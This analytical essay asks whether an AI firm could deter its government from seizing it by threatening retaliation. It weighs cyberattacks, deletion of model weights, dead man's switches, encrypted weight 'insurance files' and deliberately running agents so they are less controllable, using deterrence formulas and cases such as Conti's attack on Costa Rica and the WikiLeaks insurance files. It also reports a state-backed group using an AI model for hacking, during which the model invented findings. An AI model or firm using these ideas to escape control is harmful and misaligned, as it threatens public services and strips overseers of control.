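Companies have been easier to coerce than governments. In 2014 hackers working for North Korea broke into Sony Pictures and demanded that it drop *The Interview*, a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. Sony canceled the release, but only after the hackers had threatened violence against cinemas and the large chains had pulled out. Within days, after President Obama called the cancellation a mistake, Sony released the film online and in smaller cinemas. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast, paid hackers about $4.4 million within a day of finding their ransom note. A company can treat a ransom as a business expense,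 while a government also has to consider that giving in may encourage others to make similar threats.

### Conti's attack on Costa Rica

The closest a private group has come to coercing a whole state by cyber means was in Costa Rica in 2022. The group was Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang. Such gangs lock a victim's files and steal copies, then demand money for the key and for keeping the copies private.

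In mid-April Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million. President Carlos Alvarado, who had three weeks left in office, refused to pay. The attack spread to other public bodies, and his successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on May 8, his first day in office. Chaves said the country was at war and the attack had affected 27 institutions. Conti doubled its demand to $20 million, urged Costa Ricans to press their government to pay, and announced that it meant to overthrow the government.

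The damage was severe for a country of five million people. The finance ministry's tax and customs platforms went down, so traders had to use paper and email while goods piled up at the ports. Business groups estimated the losses at about $30 million a day. Payroll systems also failed, leaving thousands of teachers unpaid or underpaid. At the end of May a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and staff there had to work without digital records.

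Costa Rica never paid the ransom. Its main tax and customs systems came back in June, about two months after the attack, with help from Spain, the United States, Microsoft and others. Conti published most of the data it had stolen. On May 6 the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information on the gang's leaders. By late May Conti was shutting down its servers and its members were moving to smaller groups. The American and British governments later sanctioned several members. In 2023 the United States gave Costa Rica $25 million to improve its defenses.

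On money alone, the refusal looks wrong, because even the doubled demand was less than one day of the estimated losses, but paying would have financed the gang and invited others. Conti also could not promise a quick recovery. When it attacked Ireland's health service in 2021, the government refused to pay about $20 million, and Conti handed over the decryption key for free within a week. The health service still needed until September to restore its systems.

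In the first section's formula, a government can assign a negative value to giving in both because it fears the firm and because giving in makes the next threat more likely. Costa Rica turned down an offer that looked like a bargain, so a larger state might hold out against a threat that should deter it under the formula.

If Costa Rica lost $30 million a day for 60 days, the damage was roughly $1.8 billion, or about 2.6 percent of what the country produced that year. This is probably too high, because traders found ways around the broken systems and some of the trade was only delayed. The same share of the American economy would be nearly $800 billion. If the firm is worth $380 billion to the government, the price investors put on Anthropic in February 2026, then with the invented odds and costs used earlier, the government would expect to gain about $266 billion from a seizure. Officials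 would have to put the chance of retaliation above one in three before damage on the Costa Rican scale outweighed that gain. To cause that damage, the firm would have to do to the United States, which has far better defenses and an economy more than 400 times larger, what Conti did to a small, poorly prepared country.

This case is limited evidence. The security company Advanced Intelligence concluded that Conti had already decided to break up and attacked Costa Rica largely for publicity. Conti had become a liability to its members after it publicly backed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made victims afraid that paying would breach sanctions. If the gang cared little about the ransom, Costa Rica's refusal is weaker evidence of how a state would answer a serious negotiator. Conti was also demanding payment after the damage had begun, which is compellence, whereas a firm would be asking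 the government to leave it alone before any damage occurred. On the other hand, Conti's members were mostly in Russia, beyond Costa Rica's reach, while the FBI could easily reach an American firm's executives.

### What advanced AI would change

AI's clearest effect has been to lower the cost of cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security. Leaked chats showed that the ransomware group Conti had managers and dozens of salaried staff, and a firm with a capable model could do much of their work with computers it already has. Outsiders are gaining the same advantage. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one full-length attempt at an AISI range costs from $1.19 with a downloadable Chinese model to about $85 with an Anthropic model, although the cheaper model is less capable. Woodward and Rogoyski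 describe a separate assessment in which Kimi K3, another downloadable Chinese model, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

But cheaper attacks would not have changed much in the cases above, because the attackers' opponents were unwilling to give in. The states in Valeriano, Jensen and Maness's data could already afford their operations, and Conti had enough staff to disable a finance ministry.

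Speed might matter more, because it lets an attacker hit many targets at once. The NCSC received reports of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Simultaneous attacks would strain the specialists who do the repairs. Suppose a country's specialists can rebuild five agencies a week. They could restore one within days, but fifty would take them ten weeks. This is the most plausible way for AI to turn a short outage into weeks of disruption for a government, but nobody has tested it.

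AI also weakens Gartzke and Lindsay's argument about revealing a capability, which depends on secret ways in being so scarce that using one up is a serious loss. The Astra models found their own way through Zero Energy every time, and Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If a model can keep finding new weaknesses, the target gains less from closing one. A firm wouldn't need to break into anything to prove its general ability, since AISI has already published the results. But officials couldn't tell from those results whether the firm had a way into a specific target, such as the Treasury.

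The attacks reported outside the laboratory so far have not depended on new weaknesses. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC found that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited known weaknesses and gave attackers no ability that ordinary hackers lacked, but differed in their speed, persistence and low cost. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise found, before the Zero Energy result, that AI did not yet create access where basic security was sound. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude model to do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organizations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes invented findings, so people had to check its work.

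### What it would leave in place

The state would still have the advantage of being able to repair its systems. Better attacks don't destroy backups that a government keeps disconnected from its networks, and they don't stop a benefits office from answering the telephone. Defenders can also use AI to find the damage and rebuild, but they still need people to decide which systems are safe to turn back on. That is slow work, and Ireland spent months on it even though it had the decryption key. So AI could make the harm last longer without making it permanent.

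The difficulty of tracing cyberattacks would not protect the firm either. Scholars of cyber conflict worry that a victim may not know whom to punish, and AI might make the evidence harder to interpret. But an AI firm trying to deter a seizure has to say in advance that it would be responsible. If payments failed an hour after agents entered its offices, investigators would suspect the firm first, even with little technical evidence. The firm could hint at a threat and deny it later, but a vague threat is less likely to deter the government.

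Defenders will often have models comparable to the firm's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August, soon after delaying Astra because of its hacking abilities, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security tasks. Governments test frontier models before release, and American agencies were reportedly using Mythos within weeks of its announcement. If the government has the firm's own model, it can use it to search its networks for the same weaknesses the firm would find.

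Even with the model, the government might not use it in time. A defender has to fix every important weakness, often in old systems that people are afraid to switch off, while an attacker needs only one. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organizations can repair them. The NCSC now advises organizations to update exposed systems within hours, not days, which many government departments would struggle to do. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could breach some British organizations on their own. He expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if someone is monitoring the systems and can respond quickly.

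A firm's advantage would therefore be greatest in the weeks between training a new model and sharing it with anyone. Haigh expects models that anybody can download to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. By then the government would have to defend itself against such attacks whatever the firm did, and every vulnerability it fixed would also weaken the firm's threat.

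## Would the state believe the threat?

In the invented case, the agents arrive on Monday and by noon they hold the offices and the machine room. The chief executive now has to decide whether to shut down government networks, as she threatened on Friday. Doing so won't give her the company back. If she submits, the shareholders can sue for compensation and she can go home, whereas if she retaliates, she and anyone who helps her will probably go to prison. The official she telephoned can work this out before he sends anyone, so he has good reason to expect her to give in.

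A shop's threat to match a rival's price cuts is believable because the shop would match them anyway. But someone who threatens an act that would hurt both sides has no incentive to carry it out "either before the event or after", as Schelling (1980) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He benefits only if the threat works, and once it has failed, both sides would like a way to undo it. Once the state had seized the firm, prosecutors could offer immunity to any engineer who handed over the passwords, a small concession compared with the damage.

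Under American law, anyone who carried out the retaliation would risk a long prison sentence. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, deliberately damaging computers can bring up to ten years for a first offense, and up to life if someone dies as a result, which could happen if hospital systems failed. Destroying property to keep federal agents from lawfully taking it carries up to five years. According to InvestSMART, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner noticed a similar problem for blackmailers. If the victim goes straight to the police, the blackmailer can't reveal the secret without risking a longer sentence. An AI firm would be in a weaker position than a blackmailer, because the government it threatened would already employ the police.

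### The state's decision, step by step

The formulas so far leave out two possibilities. The state might disable the retaliation before it starts, and it might want to remove a firm that has threatened it. Including these requires a new set of symbols, which replaces the earlier set.

Let V be the value to the state of controlling the firm, and let k be what the state would ordinarily lose by seizing it, for example through lawsuits, compensation and departing staff. Without a threat, the state seizes the firm when V is larger than k. If V is 100 and k is 10, the state gains 90 by seizing it.

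Now suppose the firm threatens to retaliate. Let D be the damage it would do by disrupting services and destroying assets, and let p be the chance that it retaliates if able. The state weighs its gain of 90 against an expected loss of p times D. If D is 300, the threat deters the state only if officials think p is higher than 0.30.

But the threat may also give officials who wanted only the firm's technology a reason to get rid of a company willing to attack them. If the added value of removing the company, H, is 60, the state's gain rises to 150 and p has to exceed 0.50.

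Finally, let q be the chance that the state disables the retaliation first, for example by arresting the people involved. The damage then happens only if the firm tries to retaliate and the state has failed to stop it, so its probability is p(1 − q). The state seizes when

V + H − k > p(1 − q)D.

If q is 0.6, a firm that is certain to retaliate does expected damage of 0.4 × 300, or 120, which is less than the state's gain of 150. To deter the state, p would have to exceed 1.25, which is impossible, so a threat of this size would fail however sincerely the firm meant it.

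The numbers are only illustrative, and different ones can reverse the result. The table keeps k at 10 and changes the other assumptions.

| Assumption | V | H | q | D | p needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat causes no alarm and the state can't disable it | 100 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0.30 |
| Threat alarms officials | 100 | 60 | 0 | 300 | 0.50 |
| State can probably disable it too | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 300 | 1.25 (impossible) |
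| Same, with five times the damage | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 1,500 | 0.25 |
| Same as third row, but the firm concedes most of what the state wants | 20 | 60 | 0.6 | 300 | 0.58 |
| Firm concedes, no alarm, nothing disabled | 20 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0.03 |
| Firm threatens only to erase the model | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.90 |

The threat would work if the damage were much greater, but setting D at 300 is already generous to the firm. Costa Rica's losses in 2022, scaled up to the American economy, came to about twice what investors thought Anthropic was worth, and here D is three times V. A lower q would also help, but not enough by itself to make a doubtful threat work. Even if the state had no chance of disabling the retaliation, alarmed officials would seize the firm unless they thought it more likely than not to follow through.

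The firm has more control over V. The value of a seizure should include only what the state couldn't get by agreement, so offering early access or inspections reduces V. In the sixth row, a 3 percent chance of retaliation would be enough to deter the state. The firm then hardly needs a threat, since another 10 in legal costs would have the same effect.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked out the same kind of threshold in lectures he gave in 1959. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* explains his main example, a newspaper story about a New York bank teller who handed over $3,420 after an elderly woman's note said she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face. Casselman supposes that the teller loses 20 if he hands over the money, 100 if he resists and she throws the acid, and nothing if he resists and she doesn't. He should then pay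 if he thinks the chance that she would throw it if he resisted is above one in five, a figure Ellsberg called the critical risk.

The teller had a few moments to decide, and the money wasn't his. A government would have days or weeks to find out whether the firm's threat was real, and it would be giving up something it wanted for itself. It could also expect more demands from the same firm.

The p in the formula is the state's estimate, and the state can be wrong. Suppose officials put it at 0.1 when the firm has arranged things so that it is 0.9. Without H or q, they expect a gain of 60, but the true expected result is a loss of 180. The firm would lose too. Both sides do worst when the threat is real but the state takes it for a bluff, and the firm can't rule that out by being sincere.

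### The people who would have to do it

A company can retaliate only if specific employees carry out the retaliation. Suppose four people have to cooperate, and each has a 50% chance of going through with it when federal agents are in the building. If they decide independently, the chance that all four do is one in sixteen. That is far below every threshold the table gives for a firm that has not yet made concessions. Officials could lower the chance further by offering each of the four a separate deal. The firm might try to replace them with AI systems, but those might refuse too.

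People are much more likely to carry out a threat when they lose little by doing so. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought him back. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they had somewhere to go, and the board gave way within days. A threat by staff to resign if the government took over their lab would be believable for the same reason.

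Officials could also look at Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company accepted large losses over a principle. That makes its lawful refusals more credible. But it responded by going to court, and an official estimating the chance of sabotage would take that into account.

The claim that retaliation recovers nothing is weakest when the firm threatens to erase its model. An engineer who believes the government would use the model to do something terrible could think deleting the weights was worthwhile even if the company was never returned. Schelling noted that a threatener can pretend to want revenge badly enough to ignore the harm to himself, but that this works best for people who really want it that badly. Some staff at the leading labs have strong views about who should control advanced AI, and officials would be rash to assume all of them would submit.

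However, the government can lose no more than the prize if the firm deletes the model, unless it already relies on the model. D is therefore 100 in the last row of the table, and the government goes ahead with the seizure unless it puts the chance of deletion above 0.90. If it thinks it has more than a one-in-ten chance of stopping the deletion, the threat won't deter it, however determined the firm is.

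### Burning bridges

The firm would probably prefer to back down when the time came to retaliate, so it would have to make backing down difficult beforehand. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example of soldiers who burn the bridge behind them. Giving up the option to retreat improves their position, because an enemy who thought they would run has to reconsider now that they can only fight.

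A firm would have trouble making its threat believable by cutting off its own retreat, because it can always surrender, and the government has good reason to make surrender attractive. Schelling describes how the Greek commander Xenophon, when he had to attack a hill, left its occupiers a way to escape so that they would have less reason to fight. The government could do the same for the firm by offering the staff immunity and the shareholders a fair price.

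According to its published summary, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) describes other ways to make a threat believable: a threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, make the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or appear irrational.

Forfeits, or penalties for not carrying out a threat, work well when the threat is lawful. A union leader who has promised his members a strike will lose his job if he doesn't call one. An AI firm could sign a contract to pay someone a billion dollars if it failed to retaliate, but no court would enforce a contract to commit a crime. The firm could instead hand the decision to an agent abroad who is paid to retaliate, which is close to one of Schelling's suggestions, but officials might then treat the firm as the client of a foreign attacker.

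A threatener who expects to make more threats later also stands to lose his reputation if he backs down. Schelling thought this required some continuity between one dispute and the next, and a firm that has lost its independence won't have a next dispute. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on a website about the risks of extreme future suffering, adds that following through can make others fear the threatener and believe his later threats, but can also make them less cooperative. In this case the benefit would go mostly to other AI labs, whose own governments might hesitate to seize them, while the people who followed through sat in prison. A founder who cared enough about the rest of the industry might accept that, but shareholders wouldn't.

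Schelling suggested building a reputation with small threats first. If a firm withdrew a product each time the government made an unreasonable demand, officials would learn to believe its threats to withdraw products, but they still wouldn't have seen it attack anyone.

In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies bombs to anarchists protects himself by seeming irrational. He always carries explosives and keeps his hand on the detonator, so the London police leave him alone. He explains that the explosives protect him only because the police believe he would use them. Schelling doubted that a government obliged to look responsible could keep up that kind of act, and a company with directors, auditors and nervous corporate customers would find it at least as hard. It would be easier at a company where one person controls the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, because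 the board couldn't remove him. But the more convincing the act, the more officials would want that person out of charge, so p and H would rise together.

The state can also commit itself in advance, and because it writes the law, it has far more ways to do so than a firm does. Schelling observed that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect the potential victim, because it makes giving in worse than resisting. Congress could forbid officials to bargain with any firm that had threatened federal networks, or require them to take control of it. A firm that knew about the law would have little reason to make the threat. If it had already committed itself to retaliating, that commitment would only ensure that both sides suffered.

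### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's most useful idea for a threatener who would never choose disaster is the "threat that leaves something to chance." If someone in a rowing boat says "row, or I'll drown us both," his companion won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the threat can be credible even if he isn't willing to drown, because the boat might tip over in spite of him. His companion can end the danger by picking up the oars.

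An AI firm could create this kind of risk by running many AI agents with broad permissions, so that nobody could be sure what they would do if federal officers suddenly took over the systems supervising them. The Hugging Face incident makes this easier to believe than it would have been a year earlier. The main reason to expect a firm to submit is that employees would have to risk prison to retaliate, but here no employee would have to make that choice during the seizure.

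Schelling insisted that a threatener can't raise a risk by announcing it, so it isn't enough for the chief executive to say that things might get out of hand. If she says that she *may* retaliate, she only admits that the decision is still hers. She would have to actually make the systems less controllable, which would create the danger before anyone had threatened a seizure. Schelling's example is a driver who tries to disarm a hitchhiker by speeding up until a fatal crash becomes likely. The driver can only make the threat by starting to carry it out, and they may crash before the hitchhiker understands.

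Schelling also worked out when a threat of this kind is worth making. Let π be the chance of disaster that the firm attaches to a seizure. It must exceed the state's threshold, which is 0.30 in the first row of the table. But some governments will seize the firm whatever it says, because they have already committed themselves or because they misread the warning. Call the chance of that P. Suppose that keeping the company is worth 1 to the firm's leaders compared with a quiet surrender, and that disaster would leave them 5 worse off than surrender. If the state would certainly seize the firm without a threat, making one is worthwhile only when

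1 − P − 5Pπ > 0.

With π at 0.30, P has to be below 0.40. If the threat alarms officials, π has to be 0.50 and P has to be below about 0.29.

Most firms aren't facing certain seizure. If the leaders put the chance of seizure at only 10 percent, their expected payoff from keeping quiet is 0.9. With π at 0.30, the threat helps them only if it cuts that chance to below 4 percent. A threat that made seizure even slightly more likely would be a mistake. For a firm that isn't in immediate danger, this seems to me a stronger reason not to make the threat than the risk that officials won't believe it.

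A small risk of disaster could deter each step of a gradual takeover, but the firm would have to run that risk every time. Suppose the state values one more reporting rule at 5 and would lose 300 in a disaster. A 2 percent chance of disaster is an expected loss of 6, which outweighs the value of the rule. But if the state pressed on through twenty such steps, the chance of at least one disaster would reach about 33 percent, and the firm would be risking its own ruin to resist minor rules.

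### Doomsday machines and dead man's switches

The surest way to keep people from backing down is to take the decision away from them. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the extreme version in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, in a passage that a magazine later reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014). He imagined a device buried deep underground and connected to sensors all over the United States. If a computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the device would destroy all human life. Because it would act automatically, Moscow couldn't hope that an American president would back down.

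Kahn imagined the Doomsday Machine to show what was wrong with it. A coding error could set it off. Rivals would find it more provocative than almost anything short of an attack, and would rush to build their own. If deterrence failed for any reason, the machine would kill too many people and leave nobody able to intervene. He thought most leaders would rather surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. He added that the United States and the Soviet Union both had too much to lose to want such a device. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars also has too much to lose.

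According to a Hudson Institute summary of the book, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive and cheap, but also controllable and unlikely to go off by accident. It is hard to have all of these qualities at once, because if the owner can stop the machine, the enemy can hope that he will.

A firm's version would be a dead man's switch, a device that triggers harm automatically unless someone keeps preventing it. For example, the retaliation might begin if executives stopped checking in every day. This would bring p close to 1. If the state couldn't disable the switch, the threat would deter it even in the second row of the table, where alarmed officials are deterred only if p exceeds 0.50. In theory, this is the best solution to the firm's problem.

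The switch has to detect a seizure. If it triggers when someone fails to check in, a fire, a long power cut or an executive in intensive care could set it off just as a raid would. A state can also take control by court order, through a contract or with a cloud provider's help, without interrupting anyone's routine. If the firm set the switch to respond to these as well, an ordinary subpoena might trigger it. Schelling advised attaching a threat to visible acts and leaving little room for judgment, but visible acts are the ones a government can most easily avoid.

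False alarms would also give the state a reason to seize the firm. If the switch has a 1 percent chance of going off by mistake each year, the chance over ten years is nearly 10 percent. With D at 300, the state should then expect about 29 in damage from leaving the firm alone. Adding this to the state's gain from a seizure raises the threshold in the first row from 0.30 to 0.40. The firm would run the same risk of destroying itself by mistake.

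The firm would need people to build, test and maintain the switch, and any of them might refuse or inform the authorities. If twenty employees knew about it and each independently had a 5 percent chance of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 64 percent. An informer could expect leniency, while a colleague who kept quiet might face a conspiracy charge. The engineers most likely to worry about an accident would also be likely to know how to disable the switch.

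Keeping the switch secret would avoid some of this, but the state can't be deterred by a switch it doesn't know about. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union makes this mistake when it builds a doomsday machine and delays announcing it. Once the firm reveals the switch, the state can start looking for it, just as it can repair a weakness that a firm has shown it. If the switch is in California, a grand jury can demand its designs, and a judge can jail someone who refuses to hand them over.

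### The WikiLeaks insurance files

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, found a partial way around the problem of disclosure. On July 30, 2010, as Deane describes, it posted a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted file named "insurance.aes256" online, and copies on dozens of USB sticks went out by mail. Anyone could download the file but needed the key to read it. The threat was public, and the government couldn't remove it by raiding an office, because it could never collect all the copies.

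On December 3, 2010, WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange told readers of *The Guardian* that more than 100,000 people had encrypted copies of the US diplomatic cables and other material (WL Central, *Live Q&A with Julian Assange*, 2010). If something happened to WikiLeaks, he said, the key parts would "be released automatically", as CBS News also reported. British police arrested him four days later on a Swedish warrant, and no such release followed.

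In June 2016 WikiLeaks posted a much larger insurance file of 88 gigabytes. The Week's *After Julian Assange’s arrest, fate of 88GB ‘insurance’ files uncertain* (2019) explains that opening it took two keys, one that came with the download and one that WikiLeaks would release if anything happened to the organization or to Assange.

On April 11, 2019, Ecuador withdrew the asylum it had given Assange, and British police carried him out of its London embassy. The United States then revealed that it had secretly charged him the year before. People speculated that the keys would soon be released, but none is known to have come out during his five years in a British prison. In June 2024 he pleaded guilty to one count under the Espionage Act, and the court sentenced him to the time he had already served, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

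The file didn't prevent the arrest. It may have deterred something worse, such as an attempt to kill him, but nobody outside the governments concerned could know. It is also unclear why the keys stayed secret. Assange had never defined "something happens to us", so his colleagues could decide that an arrest didn't count. If the release depended on a person, that person would have seen that publishing secrets while Assange fought extradition could hurt his case. The same concern is a reason to expect an AI firm to submit. The file may also have held nothing very damaging, and no government could check.

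WikiLeaks could make a more credible threat than an AI firm could. It had already distributed encrypted files, one person could release the key in seconds, and governments had almost no chance of recovering the copies. The United States, Britain and Ecuador still acted against Julian Assange, presumably because they thought the release unlikely or the damage tolerable.

Another WikiLeaks file shows that the contents of such a device can also get out when nobody intends it. In 2011 two *Guardian* journalists published a book containing the password to an encrypted archive of the diplomatic cables, apparently believing that the password no longer worked. Copies of the archive were already circulating online. Once people realized that the password opened them, WikiLeaks published all of the roughly 250,000 cables without removing the names of people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence.

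An AI firm could imitate the insurance file by spreading encrypted copies of its weights and threatening to release the key. Officials couldn't remove that threat by seizing the firm's computers, but a single leak of the key would give the model to everyone, including the firm's competitors. Because models become outdated quickly, the firm would have to send out a new file with every major release.

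## Have threats of retaliation ever made a state back off?

Some governments have backed down when a company's allies, a gang or a foreign state retaliated, but WikiLeaks' threat did not stop the arrest of its founder. No past case closely matches an AI firm resisting its own government. The nearest come from the oil, chip, space and drug trades, and in each someone tried to punish a state for taking over a company, threatening a company's contracts or arresting a man.

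### Anglo-Iranian Oil, 1951–54

In 1951 Iran's parliament voted to nationalize the oil industry, which the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, had run since before the First World War. The company owned the refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world, and paid more in tax to Britain than in royalties to Iran. Mohammad Mossadegh, who became prime minister that April, wanted the oil, the refinery and the revenue. He also wanted the British technicians to stay and work for the new National Iranian Oil Company.

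The technicians refused. The company withdrew its tankers, the refinery shut down at the end of July, and the last British staff sailed from Abadan in early October. The company then threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, which it regarded as stolen. When the tanker *Rose Mary* tried to carry some in 1952, British forces diverted it to Aden, where a court awarded the cargo to the company. The large Western oil companies bought from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq instead. Iran's output fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day in 1950 to under 30,000 in 1952.

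Mossadegh had the wells and the refinery, and he had expected Europe to need the oil too badly to boycott it. The boycott hurt Iran because it wanted the money from selling the oil. An AI lab's customers could also leave after a seizure, but that would hurt a government less if it wanted the model for its own agencies.

The British government backed the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company and owned 51 percent of it. In 1951 the government prepared to take Abadan, Iran, by force, but President Truman opposed the plan and the cabinet dropped it.

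Two years of boycott did not make Mossadegh return the oil industry. In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped organize a coup that removed him, and the next year the new government signed an agreement with a group of Western companies. Anglo-Iranian got 40 percent of the group, less than half of its old position. American companies got another 40 percent, and Iran kept formal ownership and half the profits. In 1973 Iran also took over running the fields.

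The economic retaliation hurt Iran badly but didn't change its government's mind. The company recovered part of what it had lost only because two foreign powers helped to replace that government. No outside power could plausibly do the same for an American AI firm.

### Venezuela's state oil company, 2002–03

Venezuela had owned its oil company, PDVSA, since the 1970s, but the managers ran it largely independently. President Hugo Chávez wanted control of its policies and revenue. In April 2002 he dismissed seven executives on television. Protests followed, and then a coup that removed him for two days. After loyal soldiers brought him back, he reinstated the executives.

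That December the main business and union federations called a general strike to force Chávez out or make him hold an early election. PDVSA's managers and engineers joined it, and tanker crews anchored their ships. Oil output fell from around 3 million barrels a day in November to well under 1 million in January. Venezuela, a large oil exporter, had to import gasoline, and its economy was about a quarter smaller in the first quarter of 2003 than a year earlier.

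Chávez's government also accused staff at INTESA, the contractor that ran PDVSA's information systems, of sabotaging the oil company by disabling systems it needed. An American company, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), owned most of INTESA, and PDVSA owned the rest. Soldiers took over INTESA's operations and kept its employees out.

SAIC had insured its investment with the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a US government agency that covered American companies against political risks abroad. According to OPIC's *Memorandum of Determinations* (2004), SAIC claimed $9.7 million for expropriation. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPIC refutes PDVSA complaints over INTESA insurance claim* reports that OPIC accepted the claim as valid and found no evidence for the sabotage allegations. OPIC paid $6 million. According to Lorenzetti's *PDVSA seeks arbitration to settle INTESA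 expropriation dispute*, PDVSA replied that an independent arbitrator should decide the dispute, free of political pressure from the White House.

OPIC was part of a government that disliked Chávez, so it was not a neutral judge, although its finding did require it to pay. It is still unclear whether anyone at INTESA sabotaged anything, but the allegation was enough for Chávez to justify sending soldiers into a contractor's offices.

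The strikers had the support of business groups, unions and much of the press, but no foreign state intervened for them and the army stayed loyal to Chávez. The government restarted the wells and refineries with soldiers, retired workers and employees who had not joined the strike, which had faded by February. About 18,000 of PDVSA's 33,000 employees left or lost their jobs, according to Oil & Gas Journal. Prosecutors tried to have the strike's leaders arrested, and the union leader Carlos Ortega was sentenced to nearly 16 years in prison, though he escaped in 2006. Chávez survived a recall vote in 2004.

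By most outside estimates, PDVSA never regained its pre-strike output, partly because it had lost so many experienced people. Chávez accepted that damage to get a company that obeyed him. An AI firm's threat of mass resignation would fail against a government that also cared more about obedience than performance.

### Nexperia, 2025–26

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company. It makes cheap, basic chips, such as the ones that switch a car's lights on and off. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, placed Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before.

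Karremans explained his reasons two weeks later in a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). He believed that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. For up to a year, the order let the minister block decisions that might harm Nexperia's production or know-how. It prohibited changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Normal production could continue.

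Separately, some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. The court suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator.

Karremans kept his plan secret because he feared it would leak to the wrong people. *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (DutchNews.nl, 2025) reports that he did not even tell the Netherlands' European partners. The secrecy left Wingtech no time to move anything before the order took effect, but it did nothing to prepare the Netherlands for China's reaction.

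On October 4 China halted exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes at its plant in Dongguan. Nexperia's European factories could not fill the gap because they ship their components to China for finishing. Bruegel's *The Nexperia crisis* (2025) puts the company's share of the European car industry's needs at 40 percent, while Crellin's *China to exempt Nexperia chips from semiconductor export ban* (2025) puts its share of the industry's electronic components at 49 percent. Carmakers on several continents ran low on chips, and Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico, according to the Associated Press (2025).

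On November 19 Karremans suspended his order. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents this as a response to China's goodwill in allowing chip exports again. Bruegel attributes it to "enormous pressure from China". The order of events makes it hard to tell how much China's export ban achieved by itself. Presidents Trump and Xi met on October 30, and the United States then suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies with blacklisted Chinese owners, such as Nexperia. China lifted its ban on November 9. Karremans may have been reciprocating, but he also knew that China could stop the chips again.

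Wingtech still did not get Nexperia back, because the court's measures were separate from the government's order and stayed in force. In February 2026 the judges ordered a full investigation and upheld Zhang's suspension. They saw signs that he had changed Nexperia's strategy without consulting colleagues because he expected sanctions, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The export ban could sway a minister, who had to weigh idle car plants against his order, much more easily than judges deciding a company-law case.

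Wingtech then fought back by suing in Dongguan, China, in May for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and to regain control of Nexperia. In August the Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China.

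The court-appointed officials running Nexperia are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake. According to a Wingtech filing described in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the officials would prefer to let Wingtech keep the Chinese companies and sell control of the rest. The officials deny that they want to expropriate Wingtech and say they have not decided to reduce its holding. Karremans's order could last no more than a year, so it has probably expired, unless the time it was suspended doesn't count toward that limit.

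The dispute has hurt Nexperia, carmakers and Wingtech. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its sales rose 9.3 percent from the previous quarter to $389 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026)), but were still below the 2025 quarterly average of about $510 million. Carmakers were still short of chips in July, when Nexperia's interim chief executive expected the main bottlenecks to last until the end of the year (IO+'s *Nexperia expects an end to chip shortages* (2026)). Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and its shares have lost more than 70 percent of their value this year, according to Yicai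 Global.

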